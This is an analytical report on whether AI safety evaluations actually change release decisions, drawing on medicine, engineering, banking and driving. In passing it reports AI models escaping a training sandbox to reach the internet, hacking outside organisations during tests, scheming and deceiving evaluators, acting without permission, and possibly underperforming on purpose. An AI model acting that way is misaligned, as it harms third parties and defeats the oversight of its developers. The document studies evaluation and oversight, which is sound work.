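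The other decision was about deployment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some of its frontier models until it had better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. The relevant test here measures the safeguards rather than the model. If outsiders knew what share of dangerous requests Anthropic's filters catch and what share they must catch before release, they could check whether the hold really depends on a measurement. The hold didn't cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

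Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's announcements, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company held Mythos back from February to June, and that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Four months would be the longest delay of any case here. A company doesn't give up that much without a serious reason, but the size of the loss doesn't establish that the reason was an evaluation.

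Companies may hold back more models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who see a growing gap between what models can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were discussing whether to keep future models internal and whether to keep training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither company had announced that it would keep its whole next generation of models internal or stop training it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

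### Pauses that followed incidents

Both companies also paused some of their work between July and September 2026 because of things their models had done, not because of test scores. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, which OpenAI had tried to block. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November account of its safety practices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut those models off from the internet before it resumed training them.

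Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. The company later suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access.

Several of the incidents happened during evaluations, so it is hard to separate tests from incidents here. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during safety testing. Models from Google and Meta also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Companies changed course because of what the models did during these tests, not because of how they scored. A developer whose model got the same hacking score without escaping the test environment would have had much less reason to stop.

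Incidents can also lead developers to take later test results more seriously. GPT-6.1 tended to act without permission, the same kind of behaviour that had embarrassed OpenAI all summer. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the model despite the same results.

### Weaker promises

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the link between its test results and its decisions. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether an alarming result requires a pause now depends partly on how far behind the company's rivals are, which tests of Anthropic's own model can't measure.

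One argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A company can still do more than it has promised, as Anthropic did nine months later when it delayed training and held back models. But outsiders can't predict or enforce a voluntary hold. Tech Trenches complains that the delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, by a standard that Anthropic alone sets.

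AI companies' safety promises are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and policies often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

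Stelling and colleagues found that the policies make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to establish whether it kept its commitments, which is their most important finding for tracing an evaluation's effect. If the developer in the biology example had promised only to "consider" safeguards at a score of 70, it could release the model with or without them and still keep its promise. They also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. When a company doesn't publish its reasons for a revision, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was sensible.

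Stelling and colleagues scored written policies, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. Their scoring involved judgement, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so better policies seem feasible. They published these scores before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

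According to IT之家, OpenAI is now introducing "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. How much the requirement constrains OpenAI will depend on who can reject a safety case.

### Results without the reasoning

Even when a company publishes its evaluation results, readers often can't tell how they led to the deployment decision. In 2025, a critic who reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that they mostly failed to support the companies' claims that their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but the company still judged it below its High threshold and didn't say what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice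 tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic set thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

The critic also argued that the companies were underestimating their models. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude scored 0.21 on one set of AI research tasks, but it had scored 0.51 when the evaluation nonprofit METR tested it. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Because the scoring rule can change a result this much, a threshold does little to restrict a company that can choose the rule after seeing the model's answers.

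These criticisms don't show that the release decisions were wrong. The companies may have had good reasons that they left out of the reports, and a model can beat experts on written questions without being much help to a novice, as the trial with 153 novices suggests. But readers who can't reconstruct the reasoning can't tell whether a company based its decision on the results or had already made it.

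In a September essay quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei concedes that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He offered this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google with publishing results that are embarrassing or alarming. thezvi also thinks a less scrupulous company could easily satisfy the same reporting requirements without revealing much.

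### What outside testers can influence

Outside testers sometimes advise developers on whether to release a model, but they don't make the decision. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic reported this advice in its safety report and released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed. Anthropic was still training the model and would probably have replaced the early version anyway, so the advice may have affected its fixes more than its release decision.

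Such explicit advice is rare. According to Leicht, evaluators know they have little say over deployment, so they hand over their results and the release goes ahead. He worries that this teaches everyone to ignore evaluations. If a model that alarmed its testers is released and causes no harm, opponents of regulation can cite it the next time testers raise an alarm. He wants the results to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He also wants someone to state whether a result is a warning about the current model or about future ones. Either change would make it easier to check later whether a developer had followed the advice.

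Short testing periods limit what testers can recommend. SecureBio's four days with Astra were unusually short, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In that time they might find a loophole that the developer can close with a new filter. If they find a problem that needs weeks of retraining, the developer must either delay the launch or go ahead anyway. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Harder tests are also expensive. One evaluation company wanted to build a test from real, unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

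Testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side." METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who advises against a launch may fear losing access to the next model. This gives evaluators a reason to leave the recommendation to someone else, though it doesn't mean they soften their findings.

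Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could see what the company planned before the results came in. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. thezvi reports that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

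Some evaluators think testing a model just before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable and misaligned model could do harm earlier, during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument because it happened before any release. If he is right, the most important decisions include whether to continue training a model and what to connect it to, and a record of public releases would not show them.

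### What the law adds

Until recently, a developer that ignored an alarming result faced little more than bad publicity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act on a result even if the developer disagrees, and the threat of this may make developers more cautious. According to NPR, the Act recommends using outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

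California relies more on the companies' own promises. Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published policy, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A law of this kind makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, because a promise to withhold any model scoring above 70 is much easier to break than a promise to respond "as appropriate". thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its main safety policy, so the rules it follows may be stricter than the ones the state can enforce.

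Illinois also has an audit law. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would and followed its policy in responding to the results. They have much less to check if the policy leaves every important step to the company's discretion.

Amodei now wants legislation that goes further. As Mathur describes the proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test frontier models, and regulators could block a model's release or stop its training or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. Both the test results and the decision would then come from someone other than the developer.

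### When one company tests, decides and explains

In nearly every case above, the company that ran the tests also made the decision and explained it to the public, and it has an interest in its tests appearing to work. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the company had delayed training, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so looking cautious may not have been costly. But investment funds also had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global indexes, and Tech Trenches admits it can't separate the two effects.

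Anthropic had already mentioned the training delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus is good evidence of a delay, but not that a test result caused it.

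Admissions against a company's interest also deserve more trust. OpenAI gained some credit for caution when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also admitted that its newest model was less honest than the previous one, when it could have blamed an ordinary technical delay. This admission and the earlier plan for an October launch are strong enough evidence to refute the claim that no evaluation has ever stopped a release. However, this is only one case, and it depends on OpenAI having described the results accurately.

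Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often evaluations change decisions, because companies choose which ones to talk about and have little reason to publicise a bad result they ignored. They may also have dropped other models after poor tests and kept quiet, to avoid alarming customers or helping competitors. If OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without telling anyone, the tests would have had the same effect on the release, but sceptics could still claim that no evaluation had ever stopped a model. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, since a useful test can leave most decisions unchanged.

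## Which standards from medicine and safety engineering carry over to AI testing

Most of the conditions that made the CA-125 trial possible are missing when a developer releases an AI model. Some of the ways medicine judges a test when such a trial is impractical suit AI better. Parts of the methods that engineers, bank regulators and car-safety researchers use also suit it better, because they were designed for disasters that happen too rarely to wait for.

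### What a trial of a medical test takes for granted

A trial of whether a medical test helps patients depends on at least five conditions. Few of them hold for AI release decisions, although researchers can sometimes find a substitute for a missing one.

| What the trial needs | In the CA-125 trial | In AI release decisions | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | 1,442 women in remission | A few major releases a year, each of a different model | Many novices, conversations or decision-makers |
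| A test that stays the same | One blood test with a fixed cut-off | Questions leak or become too easy, and tools change | Secret questions that testers reuse for years |
| A comparison group | Women whose doctors didn't see the results | None, since a developer makes each release decision once | Panels that decide without seeing the results |
| An outcome during the study | Deaths over nearly five years | Common misbehaviour, but not catastrophes | Success at harmless laboratory tasks |
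| A subject that doesn't adapt to the test | A tumour can't recognise a blood test | Models can recognise tests, and developers can train for them | Tests that look like ordinary use, which solve only part of the problem |

The shortage of cases alone would rule out most trials. Suppose researchers randomly decided, before each release, whether the developer could see the model's biology test results. If serious incidents followed 10% of releases without the results and 1% with them, the researchers would need about 200 releases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.1%, they would need more than 2,000.

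Such a trial would also be hard to justify. Researchers could hide CA-125 results from doctors because nobody knew whether acting on them helped. But hiding a sign that a model can help someone make a pathogen would endanger people who had never agreed to join a study.

Developers' adaptation to tests is the hardest problem to fix, because keeping a test the same so that results stay comparable makes adaptation easier. If testers reuse the same secret questions for years, developers have longer to work out what kind of question raises or lowers the score.

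### Steadier heartbeats and more deaths

When an outcome takes too long to appear, medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a substitute they can observe sooner. A trial of a heart drug might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. AI developers do much the same when they use a benchmark score instead of measuring harm.

The best-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra heartbeats some people have after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26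 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers had already stopped using both drugs in the trial because of the deaths.

The drugs tested in CAST caused additional deaths, even though every patient had responded well by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra heartbeats. Someone who looked only at heart recordings would have called the drugs a success. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that doctors shouldn't give either drug to such patients, even though both may suppress the extra beats at first. The researchers couldn't explain how the drugs caused the deaths, so thinking more carefully about the surrogate beforehand might not have revealed the danger.

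In 1989, the year in which the trial's first results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for judging surrogates, explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions:

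1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

In simplified notation, the fourth condition is:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received shouldn't improve their prediction of the outcome. This condition apparently didn't hold in CAST, because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

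Few surrogates could meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls the definition scientifically sound but impractical for most trials. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, which is about trials of tests rather than drugs, offers a more practical rule. It recommends using a surrogate only if that would make a trial much shorter, smaller or cheaper, and says researchers should still record deaths from the cancer.

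### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a surrogate for AI testing. They want developers to measure uplift in trials with people, as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. But a trial can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. One proposal is therefore to use past trials to fit an equation that predicts *U* from several benchmark scores, with a different set of benchmarks for each danger. A developer could then estimate the uplift of a minor new version from its scores, and would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold.

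They haven't fitted the equation, and there is little data to fit it to. Their table of public studies has nine entries, five of which include a ratio. Those ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5, and the studies use different tasks and scoring. Even for the same model and the same kind of task, results vary. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, while a later Anthropic report gives 1.5. That gap is almost as large as the one between Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) and Claude Opus 4 (2.5).

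Collecting more data would be expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues want each trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, for example a fivefold improvement. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a trial needs about 55 people in each group to detect a fivefold improvement and about 530 to detect a doubling.

In Prentice's terms, the treatment is access to a particular model, the surrogate is the model's benchmark scores, and the true outcome is novices' success. Researchers would have to show that models differ in both uplift and scores, and that the two are correlated. They would also have to show that models with the same scores give the same uplift, whoever made them and whenever they came out. If two models score 74 on the biology test but one doubles novices' success and the other has no effect, the score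 is not a valid surrogate, even if the correlation across all models is high.

A relationship that holds among older models could fail in newer ones. A model that can examine photographs of a failed experiment or operate laboratory software may help novices in ways that written questions don't measure. The equation's predictions would also be unreliable if developers trained models to score low in order to avoid a full trial, or if models deliberately underperformed, as Vaccaro and colleagues warn they may.

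A benchmark can also run out of room. Suppose that older models scoring 40, 60 and 75 had uplift ratios of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0. These points lie on a straight line:

*U* = 0.5 + 0.02 × score

The line predicts a ratio of only 2.5 for a perfect score of 100. If the developer runs a new trial only when the predicted ratio reaches 5, no model will trigger one, however much it helps novices.

The ratio *U* is hard to use when almost nobody succeeds unaided. If no novice in the internet group succeeds and one in the model group does, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but one lucky novice could produce it. An ordinary regression also can't use an infinite value.

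Uplift in a safe trial is a surrogate, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on a harmless task predicts uplift on similar tasks, but in their appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of only 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation. A correlation that low might help a developer choose which trial to run next, but it would be a poor reason to release a model without safeguards.

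The equation would be more convincing if researchers fitted it to one generation of models, published its predictions for the next, and then ran the trials. They should choose some models for trials at random, because testing only those with high predicted uplift would miss dangerous models with low predicted uplift.

### Evidence for one stated purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal process for approving biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease or of the body's response to a drug. According to FDA's *Biomarker Qualification*, a draft guide to the evidence it expects, people can rely on a qualified biomarker for a specific interpretation and application within a stated "context of use". The amount of evidence FDA wants depends partly on that context, the need for the biomarker, and the benefits and risks of using it. According to DiMe, a digital-medicine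 organisation, the approach has no universal standard of evidence and no fixed figure for how closely a biomarker must track patients' health.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), also a draft, applies similar reasoning to AI models that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. The FDA asks a company to define its question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk the model poses in that role before planning how to show that the output is credible. Riskier uses require stricter checks.

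This part of medical practice carries over well because it doesn't require a large trial. For the biology test, a context of use might be: "For a model with web access and its refusals removed, a score below 50 justifies postponing a novice trial until the next major version." If a low score is misleading, the developer runs the trial late but can keep the safeguards on in the meantime. Releasing the model without safeguards would be a separate context that needs far stronger evidence. If the developer later connected the model to laboratory equipment, neither context would cover the new setup.

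The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* makes the related suggestion that the burden of evidence should depend on how much uncertainty the proposed use leaves. It also recommends that the FDA clarify what evidence companies need when they replace one measuring method with another. AI testers have the same problem whenever they replace a benchmark. They could run both benchmarks on the same twenty models to find which new score corresponds to 70 on the old one.

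The FDA's programme has been very slow, however. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hurry Up and Wait* that by July 2025 the agency had accepted 61 projects but qualified only eight biomarkers, the latest in 2018. About half of the projects were still at the first of three stages. Projects that got further took a median of 32 months to submit a detailed plan for the evidence (47 months for surrogate endpoints). The FDA then took a median of 14 months to review a plan, seven months longer than its guidance allows.

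The pace then picked up briefly. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* reports that the FDA qualified three biomarkers in November and December 2025, and that one of the 11 qualified so far is a surrogate endpoint. FDA (2026) counted 63 biomarker projects still in development on 1 January. The number of qualified biomarkers was still 11 at the end of July, according to Deo's *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (2026).

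Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) attributes the program's low output to unclear expectations and weak incentives as well as difficult science. A company that pays for the evidence has to share the benefit with its competitors, and it can't be sure that FDA reviewers will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. Many companies instead persuade the FDA to accept a biomarker for a single drug. Friends of Cancer Research, where Collins and colleagues also work, drew on a working group with many members from drug companies, which would gain from faster approval. The FDA's figures confirm that output is low, but they don't show why.

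An AI benchmark that took 32 months to reach a detailed plan would be of little use because the models it was designed for would be obsolete by then. Accepting a test for a single release would be faster, but each developer would have to produce its own evidence. Friends of Cancer Research proposes a compromise in which regulators accept a biomarker for low-risk uses first and extend it to riskier ones as evidence accumulates. An AI regulator could likewise let developers use the biology test now to decide which models need a trial, and consider it as a reason to drop safeguards only after several trials had confirmed its low scores.

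### Joining separate pieces of evidence

Medical researchers can also estimate a test's benefit without a trial of the whole process, by combining the test's accuracy with separate evidence about the treatment that follows it. This is called the linked-evidence approach. *Assessing value of innovative molecular diagnostic tests* (Akhmetov and Bubnov, 2015) describes decision models of this kind as one of the main alternatives to randomised trials. It also reports that GRADE, a group that develops methods for rating medical evidence, encourages observational studies of test strategies when randomised trials aren't feasible.

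For the biology test, the developer would need to know how many dangerous models the test flags, how often a flag leads to safeguards, and how much harm the safeguards prevent. Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous models, the developer adds safeguards to 90% of flagged models, and the safeguards prevent 70% of the harm:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50

Testing would then prevent about half the harm that dangerous models would cause if the developer released them all without safeguards. It would prevent only 17% if the true figures were 60%, 70% and 40%, and 81% if they were 90%, 100% and 90%. The developer could narrow this range by studying the most uncertain figure, which may well be the effect of the safeguards rather than the accuracy of the test. The developer would also have to count the burden of safeguards on harmless models that the test flagged.

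Multiplying the figures assumes the safeguards work as well on the models the test flags as on those in the safeguard study. This may be false if the most capable models are also the best at helping users disguise dangerous requests.

The evidence about treatment must also apply to the change the test causes. Doctors had evidence that CA-125 testing allowed early detection, and they had a standard treatment, but they had no evidence that starting it earlier was better. Likewise, a study showing that filters block most dangerous requests doesn't show that they stop a determined novice, who can rephrase a request and try again.

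### Panels that decide without the results

Linked evidence requires an estimate of how often test results change what developers do, which researchers could measure with an experiment. They might recruit 200 people with relevant experience, such as former release managers, biosecurity specialists and government officials, and divide them into 40 panels of five. Each panel would choose safeguards for 12 invented or retired models after reading files that describe each model's general abilities, its intended users, and the cost of the safeguards. Researchers would randomly decide which panels also saw the biology score for each model.

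Nobody would release a model because of the experiment, so researchers could give different panels different scores for the same invented model. Suppose panels add safeguards 40% of the time when they see no score, 65% of the time when they see a score of 74, and 20% of the time when they see a score of 40. If equal numbers of panels see each score, those panels add safeguards 42.5% of the time on average. Comparing that average with the 40% rate for panels that see no score would suggest that the test hardly affects the decision, even though the high score raises the rate by 25 percentage points and the low score lowers it by 20.

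The experiment would measure whether scores change decisions, but not whether the changes are improvements. To measure improvement, researchers would need some models whose uplift they already knew from trials with novices. Volunteers may also be more cautious than executives, who face pressure from competitors and investors.

A company could get more realistic evidence by setting up two committees for each real release. Both would receive the same file, except that only one would see the safety results. Each would record its decision, and the company would follow the committee that saw the results. This would give outsiders direct evidence of what a similar group would have decided without the test, which is missing from the public record of releases.

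Two committees will sometimes disagree even when they have the same information. To find out how often, the company would need to show both committees the results for some randomly chosen releases. With only a few releases a year, one company would learn slowly, but several could pool their records.

### Calculating the chance of a disaster

Engineers have to judge whether a reactor is safe without waiting for a meltdown. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely each part is to fail, calculate how the failures could combine, and estimate how severe the consequences would be. They accept this calculation because they can base it on smaller failures that they can observe.

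The combined failure rate of two safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer's filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and its account monitoring also misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. If one in 1,000 uses a disguise that defeats both, about 11 in 10,000 get through. Engineers can often use long records to estimate how often a shared cause, such as a flood, will disable two pumps. But attackers look for shared weaknesses and tell each other about them, so a rate that a developer measured last month may be far too low today.

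Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, checked 210 AI safety benchmarks against this approach. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. They also found that 81% looked only for risks that people had already defined. A failure calculation can't make up for this, because it covers only the failures that someone has listed.

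Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model accepts by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content in a benchmark. In a collection of real conversations, the two kinds of request made up 0.05% and 5.93% of the total. By their formula, the model would accept a self-harm request about once in 90,000 conversations and a sexual one about once in 110. (Their own table gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

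This is a better estimate of exposure than a refusal rate, but it leaves out severity. Requests for help with a pathogen are extremely rare, and one success could matter more than a million successes with other requests. A developer could set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of harm, as safety engineers do, but its estimate of the probability of a pandemic would be much less certain than an engineer's estimate of the probability that a pump will fail.

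### Inventing a recession

Bank regulators use stress tests to judge whether banks could survive a crisis. The US Federal Reserve describes a hypothetical severe recession, with falling house prices and high unemployment, and estimates how much each large bank would lose. It uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. The regulator accepts a bank's estimated performance in a hypothetical scenario in place of its performance in a real crisis.

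A financial stress test assumes a recession rather than predicting one, so a year without a recession doesn't prove the test wrong. Testers of dangerous AI capabilities could likewise specify an attack by a determined novice with six months and a modest budget, then estimate whether the model and its safeguards would prevent it. They wouldn't need to forecast how many such novices exist.

Stress tests also set the consequence of a result before anyone knows the result, and a regulator can enforce it. This would be particularly useful in AI, where the developer usually decides what a bad score means. But stress tests estimate losses from long records of how loans and investments perform in recessions, and AI testers have no comparable record of attacks. A bank that knows the scenario can also rearrange its investments to do well in it, much as a developer could train a model for a familiar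 test.

### Counting crashes without counting miles

Automated driving produces real outcomes that can be counted, but people often misread the counts. California has required companies to report each "disengagement", in which a test car leaves automated mode, for instance because a human driver takes over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* explains that the state doesn't intend these reports to be used to compare companies. Companies test different cars on different routes, and the reports left out private-road testing, simulation and some work outside California. A company could also improve its figures by choosing easier roads.

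Federal crash reports have similar limits. Some are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and they don't include miles driven. Suppose one company reports 10 crashes in a million miles and another reports 30 in 10 million. The second has three times as many crashes but 30% of the crash rate. Its rate may still be lower only because its cars drove in better weather.

A stronger study compared Waymo's crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers. Such a comparison is fair only if the roads and conditions match, and it depends on mileage records that the company holds. The distance is also too short to establish much about deaths. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have only about a 7% chance of one over 7.14 million miles. Researchers therefore accept rates of less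 serious, more common crashes as evidence of safety, and need hundreds of millions of miles to measure differences in the rarest outcomes.

AI companies could publish rates of misbehaviour per million conversations or per thousand hours of agents' work, separated by type of task. Raw incident counts would mislead, because they depend on how many people use a model and how hard the company looks for problems. Anthropic found Claude's three break-ins by reviewing its evaluation records, and a company that had the same problem but didn't review its records would have reported no incidents.
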